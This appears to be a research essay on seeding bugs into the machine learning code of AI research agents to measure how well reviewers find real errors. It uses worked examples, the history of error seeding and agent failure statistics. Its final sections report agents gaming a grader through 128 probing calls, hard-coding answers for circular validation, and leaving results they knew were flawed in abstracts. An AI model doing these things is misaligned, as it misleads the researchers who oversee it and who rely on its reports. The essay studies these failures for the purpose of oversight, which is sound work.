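# Making planted bugs resemble real errors in AI-generated machine learning code

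## Planted bugs, silent errors and the review of AI-run experiments

A research agent is an AI system that writes code, runs experiments and reports the results with little human help. Someone has to check that work and find out how good the checkers are. One way to test the checkers is to plant bugs. An organiser deliberately puts flaws into the agent's code or experiment, records what and where they are, gives the work to a reviewer and counts how many the reviewer finds. The same material can also be used to train reviewers. However, the organiser cares about real errors, which are the flaws an agent makes unprompted while doing its task. A score on planted bugs is informative about real errors only as far as the two are alike.

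### What a reviewer gets to see

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, which picks a hypothesis in machine learning, turns it into a plan, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In its first public run, which lasted 417 hours, it produced 166 papers at about $1,120 each. Every paper has a run record containing the code, configuration, logs, result files and the report itself. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers, and could check the text against the code repository, experiment logs and raw output data.

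In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outside reviewer needs to reproduce a run.

An experiment in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) shows how much the missing material matters. A language model looked for four kinds of flaw in agents' research projects, with 200 cases for each kind, half of them flawed. Given only the finished paper, the model flagged 47% of the flawed cases and 44% of the sound ones, which is close to guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it flagged 78% of the flawed cases and 30% of the sound ones.

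The 47% and the 78% are recall, the share of the flaws present that a reviewer finds. The 44% and the 30% are false-alarm rates, the share of sound items that a reviewer flags as flawed. Neither measure means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a recall of 100%. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted the auditor from Luo and colleagues to 96 agent-made repositories. Going by the scores they report, it flagged nearly everything: all 28 repositories whose code was inconsistent with the paper and 66 of the 68 whose code was fine.

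### Why real errors are not enough

You can't compute recall without knowing how many flaws there are, and nobody knows that number for real work. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers who flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers. The volunteers may have caught nearly all of the bad papers or a third of them, and we can't tell which from their reviews.

There are ways around this, but each has a flaw. One is to search thoroughly and treat the errors found as the complete set. Shen and colleagues found their 28 by having three AI models propose problems independently, having three authors verify each one, and then rechecking the repositories where nothing had turned up. The search was careful, but the count leaves out any error that everyone missed, so recall measured against it tends to be too high.

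Another way is to rely on tests that specialists wrote. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) does this for scientific code, using numeric tests by scientists, but reports that an independent audit found that some of those tests reject correct solutions. For the study's data-checking part, the researchers injected the faults themselves.

When bugs are planted, the organiser knows how many there are and can calculate what share of them a reviewer finds. Luo and colleagues also planted flaws where natural cases were scarce. To get examples of leakage, they edited the agents' code so that the training set included the test set, and altered the logs to match. The code and run that receive a planted bug are its host. A host may also contain real errors, and a reviewer who reports one hasn't raised a false alarm, even if it isn't on the organiser's list.

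### Silent errors

An error that crashes the program seldom reaches a reviewer, because the agent can read the error message and try again. Reviewers mainly have to catch silent errors, which let the code run to the end and produce a plausible but wrong result.

To find silent errors, somebody has to read the code and think about what it computes, because running it again does not expose them. Shen and colleagues found that in eight of 33 repositories whose reported numbers could be reproduced, the code still did not match the claims. Having the agent redo the task may not help either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the wrong fixes a model produced in five runs at the same task were nearly identical. The model had misread the task the same way each time, so agreement between runs was not evidence that the answer was right.

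### One script, four flaws

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a small neural network beats ridge regression, a standard linear method, at predicting a grade of 0, 1 or 2. There are 550 rows of data with 2,000 features each. Both models output a number, and a prediction counts as correct if it rounds to the right grade. Stripped to its essentials, the agent's script looks like this:

```python
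X, y = load_data()                          # y holds a grade of 0, 1 or 2 per row
(X_tr, y_tr), (X_va, y_va), (X_te, y_te) = split(X, y, seed=0)

selector = SelectKBest(f_regression, k=20).fit(X_tr, y_tr)
X_tr, X_va, X_te = map(selector.transform, (X_tr, X_va, X_te))

def loss(pred, target):                     # pred: shape (n, 1); target: shape (n,)
    return ((pred.squeeze(1) - target) ** 2).mean()

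def accuracy(model, X, y, batch=100):
    correct = 0
    for i in range(0, len(y), batch):
        pred = model.predict(X[i:i+batch])  # shape (n,)
        correct += (pred.round() == y[i:i+batch]).sum()
    return correct / len(y)

baseline = tune(Ridge, X_tr, y_tr, X_va, y_va, trials=50)
new = tune(SmallNet, X_tr, y_tr, X_va, y_va, trials=50, loss=loss)
print(accuracy(baseline, X_te, y_te), accuracy(new, X_te, y_te))
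```

The `split` function puts 330 rows into a training set, 110 into a validation set and 110 into a test set. The selector keeps the 20 features that correlate most strongly with the grade in the training rows. `tune` trains a model under 50 different settings and keeps the version that does best on the validation rows. The script doesn't use the test grades until the last line. Each flaw below changes a few lines of this clean version, but the script still runs to the end and prints two believable accuracies.

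Leakage, the passing of information from the test data into the building of the model, takes no more than moving the selection above the split:

```python
selector = SelectKBest(f_regression, k=20).fit(X, y)
X = selector.transform(X)
(X_tr, y_tr), (X_va, y_va), (X_te, y_te) = split(X, y, seed=0)
```

Now the test grades help to choose the features. In 550 rows, about one irrelevant feature in a hundred correlates with the grade beyond ±0.11 by chance. Out of 2,000 features that makes 20, enough to fill the whole selection even if no feature carries any information. If the selector uses only training rows, these chance correlations average out to zero in the test rows, and the test accuracy shows that the features are worthless. If it uses all the rows, the correlations are present in the test rows too, and both models can score better than they would on new data. The models may still rank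 in the same order, but their accuracies are wrong. Luo and colleagues told their auditor to check that no test data had entered training, feature extraction or tuning.

The baseline becomes unfair with one changed line:

```python
baseline = Ridge().fit(X_tr, y_tr)
new = tune(SmallNet, X_tr, y_tr, X_va, y_va, trials=50, loss=loss)
```

Suppose a script gives the new method, a network, 50 tuning trials and leaves ridge regression at its default settings. The network scores 0.82 and ridge scores 0.78, so the new method appears to lead by four points. With tuning, ridge would have scored 0.84, two points ahead of the network. Ding and colleagues list a weak baseline first among the things an agent's claim may rest on. This flaw is hard to review because the lines that set up the two models are each correct code, and only the unequal tuning makes the comparison unfair. The agent can also truthfully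 write that it compared the network with ridge regression.

A metric bug can hide in the averaging:

```python
def accuracy(model, X, y, batch=100):
    scores = []
    for i in range(0, len(y), batch):
        pred = model.predict(X[i:i+batch])
        scores.append((pred.round() == y[i:i+batch]).mean())
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The 110 test rows fall into one batch of 100 and one of 10. If the network gets 90 right in the large batch and 5 in the small one, the batch accuracies are 0.90 and 0.50, which the faulty function averages to 0.70. The true accuracy is 95/110 = 0.864. The function gives each row in the small batch ten times the weight of a row in the large one, which can reverse a comparison between models. A baseline that gets 85 out of 100 and 8 out of 10 right scores 0.825, well above the network's 0.70, though its true accuracy of 93/110 = 0.845 is lower than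 the network's. With 200 test rows, the batches would be equal and the same code would give the right answer, so whether this is an error depends on the host.

The shape error comes from leaving out a single call:

```python
def loss(pred, target):
    return ((pred - target) ** 2).mean()
```

The network's predictions form a column of shape (n, 1) and the targets a flat list of shape (n,). Numerical libraries in Python do not reject this subtraction. They stretch both sides to fit ("broadcasting") and return an n-by-n table with every prediction minus every target. Take two rows with targets 0 and 2. Perfect predictions give the differences 0, −2, 2 and 0, whose squares average to 2. Predicting 1 for both rows gives 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the squares average to 1. The worse predictions get the better score. In general, for predictions $p_i$ and targets $t_j$ with mean $\bar t$,

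$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(p_i-t_j)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar t)^2+\mathrm{Var}(t),$$

and the right-hand side is smallest when every prediction equals the average target. Training therefore pushes the network towards one constant answer. The loss still falls as training goes on, down to the variance of the grades, so the curve in the log looks ordinary. Ridge regression has its own loss and is unaffected. The agent ends up reporting that the network does not beat the baseline, which is a perfectly plausible thing to find. Tang and colleagues deliberately let their system write up negative results, and in a set-up like that the bug could become the paper's finding.

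### Error seeding and mutation testing

Planting bugs is much older than research agents. In 1970 the programmer Gerald Weinberg proposed it as a way to train programmers and keep them alert. He borrowed the idea from radar crews, whose screens occasionally showed artificial events so that the operators would stay alert for real ones. Planted bugs were soon used for statistical estimates too. A January 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, credits H. D. Mills with the idea of estimating the number of bugs in a program the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by adding marked ones and counting how many are caught again.

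McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, gives an example with numbers. A team plants 50 bugs. The testers find 31 of them, along with 600 errors that nobody planted. If testers find both kinds equally well, then

$$\frac{\text{planted bugs found}}{\text{planted bugs}}=\frac{\text{real errors found}}{\text{real errors present}},$$

and the program had about 600 × 50/31 ≈ 967 real errors to begin with.

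The 1977 report also covers a variant that needs no planted errors and could give recall on real work if all errors were equally easy to find. Two people debug the same program without contact. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 25, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25/6 ≈ 83. But the report describes the assumption of equal difficulty as doubtful, because some errors turn up for any debugger and others are consistently hard to find. Where that is so, both people find the easy errors, the overlap is large, and the estimate leaves out the hard ones, which would include silent errors.

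Mutation testing, also from the 1970s, uses planted faults to evaluate a program's automatic tests instead of people. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change made by a fixed rule, called a mutation operator. A typical operator replaces `<` with `<=`. A test kills the mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. The share of mutants killed is used to measure how thorough the tests are, assuming that tests which catch small planted changes also catch the more complicated faults that people make.

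The script's bugs differ in how easily tests detect them. A rule that deletes function calls would turn the clean `loss` into the shape error. A test with two perfect predictions for the targets 0 and 2 detects that mutant, because the original returns 0 and the mutant returns 2. No test on 200 rows detects the metric bug, but a test on 110 rows does if the two batches differ in accuracy. It is hard to think of an ordinary test that would detect the unfair baseline, because every function in the script works.

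*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, uses the lake example again to show how estimates from planted bugs can go wrong. Suppose the lake holds chub and trout. Tagging 1,000 chub and counting how many of them anglers catch gives a fair estimate of the number of chub. It gives an estimate of the number of trout only if trout are as easy to catch as chub, or if we know how much harder or easier they are to catch. Planted bugs likewise give an estimate of real errors only if both are equally easy to find, or if we know the difference.

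The testers in McConnell's example found 62% of the planted bugs, which led to an estimate of 967 real errors in the program. If they find real errors only half as well, the program had about 1,935, and the counts would look the same. McConnell also recommends planting only bugs that consist of one or two added lines, because those are safe to remove. That is good advice for cleaning up, but there is no reason to think that real errors take the same form. When is a reviewer's success with planted bugs evidence of success with real ones?

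## What it means for a planted bug to resemble a real error

Real errors seldom consist of added lines. In *Field Studies on Resilience*, Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues classified 668 faults found in twelve open-source programs after release. In 429, the programmer had left something out, and in 221, the code was there but wrong. Just 18 were surplus code, the only kind of bug that McConnell's rule would plant.

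Planted bugs can resemble real errors in six respects: their surface form, the mix of kinds, their place in the code, their effect on the results, their fit with the rest of the run record, and their difficulty for a reviewer. Getting one of these right doesn't guarantee getting the others right.

### Right in one respect, wrong in another

Planted bugs can match real errors in how common each type is, such as leaking test data or treating a baseline unfairly, but still be in the wrong places. For example, agents might mostly leak test data in a helper file that loads the data, while the organiser always plants the leak in the main script, which reviewers open first. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, found a similar mismatch in programs used to compare fuzzers, which are tools that look for security bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs.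 Most of the planted bugs came from LAVA, a tool that records a run of the program and inserts bugs along the path the run took. The planted bugs clustered on the program's main path, which fuzzers reach anyway, while the known real bugs were in very different places.

A planted bug in the right place can still look artificial. Bundt and colleagues mention variable names obviously generated by a tool and data flows that don't fit the rest of the program. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, also point out that a real fault in machine learning code often combines problems in the data preparation, the network and the training settings, whereas the usual mutation tool for training code makes one change at a time.

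A planted bug can also look like a real error without having the same effect. An agent might well leak test data by moving feature selection above the split, and in the example with 2,000 features this could seriously distort the results. But if the host has only 20 features, a selector that keeps 20 will keep them all, whichever rows it is fitted on, so the code looks like a leak but the results don't change.

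The reverse is just as easy to arrange. In the unfair comparison, ridge regression scored 0.78 because the agent had not tuned it, and tuning would have brought it to 0.84. An organiser can get the same 0.78 from a tuned baseline like this:

```python
print(accuracy(baseline, X_te, y_te) - 0.06, accuracy(new, X_te, y_te))
```

The planted bug has the same effect as the real error, including the wrong conclusion about which method is better. But no agent makes this error by accident, and a reviewer can spot it without knowing anything about fair baselines.

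In ordinary software too, how much a planted fault looks like a real one is a poor guide to how similarly it behaves. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) compared 592 real faults in Java programs with artificial ones planted by four tools. It scored each pair on how similar the code was and on how much the tests they failed overlapped. The planted faults that looked most like the real one averaged 0.42 out of 1 for similarity in behaviour, and those that looked least like it averaged 0.40. In one example, the real fault is a missing check for an empty value. A planted fault that replaces the check with `true` behaves in the same way, though its code scores only 0.48 for similarity. These results are based on automatic tests, which only run the code. Human reviewers read it, so appearance may matter a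 good deal more in code review.

The run record also has to match the code after the bug is planted. If the organiser removes the baseline's tuning but leaves the old log in place, the baseline scores 0.78 when the code is run and 0.84 in the log. A reviewer can then find the bug by comparing the two numbers, even if its kind, place and form are all realistic.

A planted bug may not be as hard to find as a real one, even if its record is consistent, like the one Luo and colleagues made for their leaks. Adding the test set to the training set, as they did, would increase the example script's training rows from 330 to 440, and a log of row counts would list 440, 110 and 110. The log would agree with the code, but anyone who added up the counts would find the leak, because they total 660 and the dataset has only 550 rows. Selecting the features before the split is also leakage, but it leaves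 every count unchanged.

### Splitting the gap into mix and realism

A short calculation separates the damage done by a wrong mix from the damage done by everything else. Let $p_k$ be the share of real errors that are of kind $k$, and $r_k$ the reviewer's recall on them. Let $q_k$ be the share of planted bugs of that kind, and $s_k$ the recall on those. Overall recall is $\sum p_k r_k$ on real errors and $\sum q_k s_k$ on planted bugs. Adding and subtracting $\sum q_k r_k$ gives

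$$\sum_k q_k s_k-\sum_k p_k r_k=\underbrace{\sum_k (q_k-p_k)\,r_k}_{\text{mix}}+\underbrace{\sum_k q_k\,(s_k-r_k)}_{\text{realism}}.$$

The mix error comes from planting kinds of bugs in different proportions from those found among real errors. It remains even if every planted bug is exactly as easy to find as a real error of its kind. The realism error comes from planted bugs that are easier or harder to find than real errors of the same kind. A bug's place, form, effect and fit with the run record contribute to the realism error insofar as they change what reviewers find.

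Here is an invented case with two kinds of error:

| | Real share $p$ | Real recall $r$ | Planted share $q$ | Planted recall $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Unfair baseline | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The reviewer's recall on real errors is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. Their recall on planted bugs is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60, so the drill makes them look nearly twice as good as they are. The mix of bugs accounts for 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.06 of the 0.26 gap, because the organiser planted too many leaks and leaks are easier to find. Lack of realism accounts for the other 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20, because planted bugs of each type are easier to find than real ones.

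An organiser who knows the real shares can correct for the mix without planting new bugs by weighting the planted recalls by $p_k$ instead of $q_k$. That gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, which is still 0.14 too high. Since the reweighting removes the mix error, the remaining error comes entirely from the planted bugs' lack of realism.

After reweighting, recall is overestimated by 0.14 rather than 0.20 because the planted leaks, the less realistic of the two kinds, count for a fifth of the total instead of half. Their recall is 0.3 too high, against 0.1 for the baselines. The other 0.06 comes from mix and realism jointly, which statisticians call an interaction, but the formula counts it under realism. *Decomposition of Differences* (Iams and Thornton, 1975) uses census data to show that ignoring an interaction can affect the results. The 0.14 is what matters to the organiser, because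 no choice of weights based on the real shares will remove it. Removing it would require the values of $r_k$, and an organiser who had those would not need the drill.

Reweighting also can't help with a kind of bug that nobody planted, since there is no $s_k$ to weight. This is a practical worry with automatic tools. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), the mutation tool DeepCrime can fully reproduce only 20% of the faults in several collections of deep learning bugs. The figure rises to 43% without two of the collections. One uses a software library that DeepCrime doesn't support, and the other consists of array shape errors, for which no mutation operators exist.

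The two parts of the gap can also have opposite signs. Suppose the planted leaks and baselines were slightly harder to catch than real ones, with recalls of 0.44 and 0.24. Planted recall would then be 0.34, exactly equal to real recall, but only because a mix error of +0.06 cancels a realism error of −0.06.

### What dependability engineers learned about kinds and places

Engineers who build fault-tolerant systems have worried for decades about whether planted faults resemble real ones. They plant faults in one component to test whether the rest of the system copes, and the result means little if such faults never occur in practice. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996) used records of the faults found in one release of a large IBM operating system to decide what to plant. Duraes and Madeira (2006), in *Emulation of Software Faults*, did the same with the 668 faults from open-source programs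 described above.

They worked from patches, the code changes by which developers had corrected the faults. They assigned each fault to a broad class, then noted whether something was missing, wrong or surplus, and finally which piece of code it was. The broad classes came out much as they had in the IBM data:

| Class of fault | Open-source programs | IBM data |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment (a variable gets a wrong value or none) | 21.4% | 22.0% |
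| Checking (a condition is missing or wrong) | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Interface (components pass each other the wrong thing) | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| Algorithm (a step is missing or wrong) | 40.1% | 43.4% |
| Function (the fix needs a change of design) | 6.1% | 8.7% |

The detailed types are specific enough to define which bugs a tool should plant, but the classes are too broad. Twelve of the types covered half of all the faults. The most common, at 10%, was a missing `if` together with the statements it guards, and the next, at 9%, was a missing function call. Types like these became rules for G-SWFIT, a fault-injection tool, and each rule includes conditions on the surrounding code.

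I only partly trust the agreement between the two columns, because individual programs can differ a lot from the average. In the text editor Joe, for example, 45% of the faults were in checking. Field data of this kind will also undercount silent errors, since a patch exists only if somebody noticed that something was wrong.

Knowing which kinds of faults to plant also doesn't determine where to plant them. The rules allowed a fault anywhere in the program that met their conditions. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, examined the consequences by planting more than 76,000 faults, one at a time, in the database systems MySQL and PostgreSQL and in RTEMS, a small operating system for embedded devices. Natella ran 50 of the developers' own tests on each faulty version, for a total of 3.8 million runs. Natella reasoned that the faults worth imitating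 are those that survive until release, and that developers would catch a fault well before then if more than half of the tests detected it. Such faults were therefore counted as unrepresentative.

By this standard, 15% of the planted faults in MySQL were unrepresentative, as were 23% in PostgreSQL and 72% in RTEMS. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2010) had also found 15% for a database system in *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*. The journal article on the larger experiment, *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013), gives the result as "up to 72 percent", which is the figure for RTEMS, the smallest and best-tested system. The full RTEMS test suite runs 96% of the system's code, so few planted faults go undetected.

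Natella found that representative and unrepresentative faults had clearly different distributions over files and functions, but no significant difference in type. Type may still matter in general, because all the types in the experiment already came from field data. But the result does suggest that an organiser who has chosen realistic types can still spoil the drill by placing them at random. In *IBIR*, Khanfir, Koyuncu and colleagues (2020) went further and used the text of users' bug reports to find the lines where a similar fault would be plausible. They tried to imitate 157 real faults and compared which tests failed. The median similarity to the real fault was 0.58, against 0.0 for the same number of ordinary mutants at random places.

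One weakness of Natella's standard is that it counts a fault as representative even if no test detects it. No test detected about 12,000 of the 39,539 faults in MySQL. Natella ran a much heavier workload on a third of these, for half an hour each, and only 1% caused a failure. Natella concludes that these faults are hard to find, but some of them may be harmless.

The basic idea still applies to research agents. A planted bug that would have crashed the run or failed one of the agent's routine checks is not the kind of error that reaches a reviewer.

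### Is equal difficulty enough?

Natella's standard depends only on how many tests detect a fault, so it is a standard of difficulty. Offutt and Hayes (1995) had argued for judging planted faults this way in *A Semantic Model of Program Faults*. They distinguish a fault's syntactic size, the fewest statements or tokens one must change to correct it, from its semantic size, the share of possible inputs for which the program gives a wrong answer. A minus sign in place of a plus inside a loop is a tiny syntactic fault, but it can make the output wrong for every input. Computing the mean instead of the median takes quite different code, but gives the same answer for many lists of numbers.

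Offutt and Hayes consider a collection of planted faults realistic if their semantic sizes are distributed about the same way as those of real faults, even if nothing else matches. They applied this idea to 55 faults that one of them had helped to plant by hand in C++ programs, following lists of common mistakes. Fifteen of the faults were each detected by at least 80% of the tests, which Offutt and Hayes thought made them "close to useless" for an experiment.

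The decomposition gives this view some support. If planted recall equals real recall, the drill has produced the right number, whether or not the bugs look like anything an agent would write. On this view, an organiser has reason to care about form or place only as a means to the right difficulty.

One reason is that two bugs can be equally hard without the same people finding them. Ojdanic and colleagues give a small example with five tests. Tests 0 and 1 detect the real fault, and tests 1 and 2 detect a certain mutant. Each is detectable by two tests out of five, so they are the same size. But anyone who judges the tests by this mutant will give credit to test 2, which misses the real fault, and none to test 0, which catches it. To measure the agreement they use the Ochiai coefficient,

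$$\frac{|F\cap M|}{\sqrt{|F|\cdot|M|}},$$

where $F$ is the set of tests that detect the real fault and $M$ the set that detect the mutant. It is 1 if the sets are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. Here it is $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 2}=0.5$. Put reviewers in place of tests, and the drill gets the average recall right while ranking the reviewers wrongly.

Difficulty also depends on review conditions such as the time limit. An organiser can lower recall to 30% by burying a wrong constant in a 3,000-line file. Recall can be just as low for an unfair baseline, because reviewers have to think of comparing two lines that are each correct. With more time, reviewers would probably find many more of the buried constants but hardly any more of the unfair baselines, so the two are equally hard only under the original time limit.

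LAVA's early planted bugs were triggered when an input value equalled a fixed number, and fuzzers found ways to guess the number. Bundt and colleagues built a version in which three input values have to satisfy an equation. Changes like this made the bugs harder to find, but the bugs stayed on the main path and still differed considerably from real ones.

I think Offutt and Hayes are right only when the goal is one overall score, and only for reviewers and conditions where someone has already checked that the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real errors. If the goal is to compare reviewers, or to predict the effect of a new tool or a longer time limit, the planted bugs also have to be hard for the same reasons as the real errors.

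### Measuring reviewers and training them

An overall score depends on the mix of errors, so a drill used for measurement should give the score for the real mix. But planting bugs in the real proportions can leave too few of a rare kind to measure recall on it well. If a kind makes up 5% of real errors, a drill with 40 bugs contains only two of them, and measured recall on that kind can only be 0, 50 or 100%. If the real shares are known, it is better to plant ten or twenty bugs of that kind and reweight the results afterwards.

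In training, a rare kind of bug can deserve more practice than a common one if missing it does more damage. Suppose that, of the two kinds in the table, a missed leak does ten times as much damage as a missed unfair baseline. Out of 100 real errors, 20 are leaks and 80 are unfair baselines. If practice raises recall on leaks by ten percentage points, the reviewer catches two more leaks, which prevents as much damage as catching 20 more unfair baselines. The same improvement on unfair baselines catches only eight more, so leaks deserve more of the practice even though they are a quarter as common. In an extreme case, Weinberg's radar crews were given artificial events because real ones were too rare to keep anyone alert.

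The testing literature makes a similar distinction. Offutt and Hayes want planted faults to match the sizes of real ones when the aim is to measure testing, but suggest that smaller, harder faults may be better when the aim is to improve the tests. Ojdanic and colleagues illustrate this with another mutant from their example, which only test 0 detects. It is a poor measure of the tests because test 1 misses it but catches the real fault. It is still as good a target for someone writing tests as a perfect copy of the real fault would be, since test 0 also detects that fault. By analogy, a training bug can be harder to find than real errors as long as the work needed to find it would also expose the real ones. Experiments on software tests can't show whether people's skills carry over in this way.

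A distorted mix of bugs can teach trainees bad habits. Those who find leaks in half of their exercises may start to look for leaks first and stop once they find one, or flag harmless code that resembles a leak. Telling trainees the real proportions might help, as might finishing with some exercises that use the real mix.

A planted bug must still resemble real bugs of its kind. If anything, training makes this requirement stricter, because trainees practise looking for whatever exposes the planted bug, including traces of the planting itself. Natella describes a web security case in which the organisers chose the kind of bug for the harm it does and based its form on field data. A study had found that most real vulnerabilities came from missing checks on user input, so researchers planted missing checks and used them to train code inspection teams.

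## Which errors AI research agents make, and how often

To plant realistic bugs, an organiser has to know what agents get wrong. Engineers who planted faults in ordinary software could work from years of patches and fault reports, but the records for research agents are much more limited. The two most useful error counts date from 2026. One covers machine learning code but includes only 96 repositories. The other covers 800 runs across seven sciences, and an AI system did most of the labelling.

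### Ninety-six repositories compared with their reports

Shen and colleagues took their repositories from AutoSOTA, an automated system that tries to improve on the best published results in machine learning. They looked for static inconsistencies, which are mismatches between the code and the agent's report that a reader can find without running anything. They found at least one in 28 of the 96 repositories. Some had more than one, so the counts below add up to 33.

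| Inconsistency | Repositories | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code departs substantially from the described method | 10 | 10% | 6–18% |
| Leakage | 7 | 7% | 4–14% |
| Reported settings missing from the code or replaced | 4 | 4% | 2–10% |
| Described method missing from the code | 4 | 4% | 2–10% |
| Module exists but does nothing during the run | 1 | 1% | 0–6% |
| Hard-coded results | 1 | 1% | 0–6% |
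| Invented dataset | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |
| Other, such as undocumented settings | 6 | 6% | 3–13% |

The last column shows which underlying rates are compatible with each count. For leakage, it contains every rate $p$ that satisfies

$$\left|\frac{7}{96}-p\right|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{96}},$$

which gives 3.6% to 14.3%. With intervals this wide, leakage could well be more common than code that departs from the method, despite the lower count. Invented datasets never turned up, but they could still occur in nearly 4% of such repositories. The intervals also allow only for chance in which repositories the sample happened to contain. If the auditors overlooked some leaks, the true rate is higher than these figures suggest.

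In one of the departures, the agent reported cutting the error in estimating treatment effects from 0.183 to 0.154 by giving the model each subject's estimated probability of receiving the treatment. The code used a different technique. Rerunning it might well produce 0.154 again, but would not reveal that the explanation was false.

The audit looks for inconsistencies between an agent's report and its code, so it misses unfair comparisons that the report discloses. If an agent leaves its baseline untuned and says so, the report and the code agree, so the table has no row for unfair baselines. The ten departures from the described method might include metric or shape errors, but the category doesn't separate those from a wrong choice of algorithm.

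### Forty-five failure patterns in 800 runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents, which combined eight language models with three software frameworks, on 100 tasks from published papers in seven sciences, including chemistry, biology and geophysics. For each task, the agent received some background and an open question, but not the paper's answer, and had to plan a study, carry it out, write it up and review its own report. Thirty of the tasks came with a score to beat.

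Human experts read some of the runs in full and grouped the failures they saw into 45 patterns. Fei and colleagues then labeled all 800 runs with an AI judge, an agent built on Claude Opus 5. The judge could read each run's logs, code, data and report, and execute code to check suspicious numbers. It wrote up the problems it found, and a second pass matched each problem to one of the 45 patterns or to none.

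Three experts also labelled 50 of the runs. The judge found 81% of the patterns the experts had found, and 85% of the patterns it reported were also in the experts' labels. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.75, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A simpler judge that read only the transcript reached 0.53. The experts reached 0.85 among themselves, after five rounds in which they also refined the definitions.

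| Failure pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Agent notices a serious flaw but leaves it in | 82.5% |
| Code differs from the reported method | 72.1% |
| Circular validation | 69.0% |
| Metric misalignment | 68.1% |
| Weak or missing baselines, or no test of which component matters | 46.8% |
| Execution faults and numerical instability | 25.8% |
| Tuning to the grader, or leakage | 10.1% |

Circular validation means giving a method a test it can hardly fail. In one task, an agent had to learn from noisy observations how a system changes over time. The agent hard-coded the equations that had generated the data, including the correct constant, and reported an error of exactly zero.

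Another agent compared a simple, interpretable model with a neural network for forecasting a building's energy use. The simple model won by 22.4%, but the network had hardly learned anything. The agent wrote in its own review that the baseline was almost certainly broken and the finding uninterpretable, yet it left the 22.4% in the abstract. A reviewer can find this real error just by reading the run record, whereas a bug planted after the run has no such note unless the organiser writes one.

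The 82.5% figure may depend a good deal on the set-up, though, because every agent had instructions to finish by naming the weakest point in its paper, but not to go back and fix it.

Engineering faults, such as crashes and unreadable output files, make up 7.9% of the 12,712 hits, where a hit is one pattern found in one run. The share of runs with an engineering fault is higher, because the average run had about 16 hits. One engineering pattern alone, execution faults and numerical instability, affected a quarter of all runs.

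Sixteen failure patterns per run is a high count, and the procedure may have inflated it. The judge's instructions asked for 25 to 40 separate problems per run. An automatic check normally rejected any write-up with fewer than 28 and required at least five more in the next attempt. These requirements may have led the judge to count minor flaws as failures. The judge's agreement with the experts doesn't rule this out, because the experts labelled the runs under the same rubric.

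Metric misalignment means that the agent measured something that doesn't reflect the goal of the research. The figure for this pattern has a further problem, because some of the hits may be sensible choices that merely differ from the original paper's. In one run, the paper had measured prediction error, whereas the agent, which had never seen what the paper measured, reported differences in how many firms of each size had adopted a technology.

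### How well the four textbook flaws fit

None of these studies counts leakage, unfair baselines, metric bugs and shape errors separately, so each has to be documented from different sources. The evidence is much better for some of these errors than for others.

Leakage is fairly well documented. Shen and colleagues found it in 7% of repositories, and Fei and colleagues found leakage or tuning to the grader in 10% of runs. Luo and colleagues tested for it by giving two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, an invented task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that never sees those labels can't be expected to score much above 80% or 70%, respectively, so a higher score is suspicious.

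A check of 40 runs found no case of an agent peeking at the test data. This is consistent with the other counts, because when something fails to occur in $n$ independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, or 7.5% here. The agents also received data already split into training and test sets, which removed one opportunity for error.

The trap caught a different error, in which agents replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data they had generated themselves. This happened in 7 of the 40 runs, and the papers did not always mention it. Several of those runs reported 100% accuracy on a test where accuracy should not have exceeded 80% or 70%. An organiser who plants only the four textbook flaws would miss this kind of error, as well as methods described in the report but missing from the code.

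The leakage that agents do commit is often subtler than training on the test set. One agent in the study by Fei and colleagues called the grading service 128 times to find the decision thresholds with the best accuracy on the hidden test data. That was hardly an honest mistake, but a system can also select on test scores without any agent deciding to do so. Luo and colleagues gave the component that chooses which experiment to report five candidates whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. In The AI Scientist v2, the component chose the top candidate in 82% of trials. When they reversed only the test scores, it chose that candidate in just 31.5% of trials and the one with the worst training and validation scores in 49%.

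The test data had influenced the result even when every training script was clean, because the leak was in the software that ran the agent. A reviewer who reads only the experiment's code would miss it. To create leaks for their detection test, Luo and colleagues had put test rows into the training set, which differs in form and place from the leakage they had observed.

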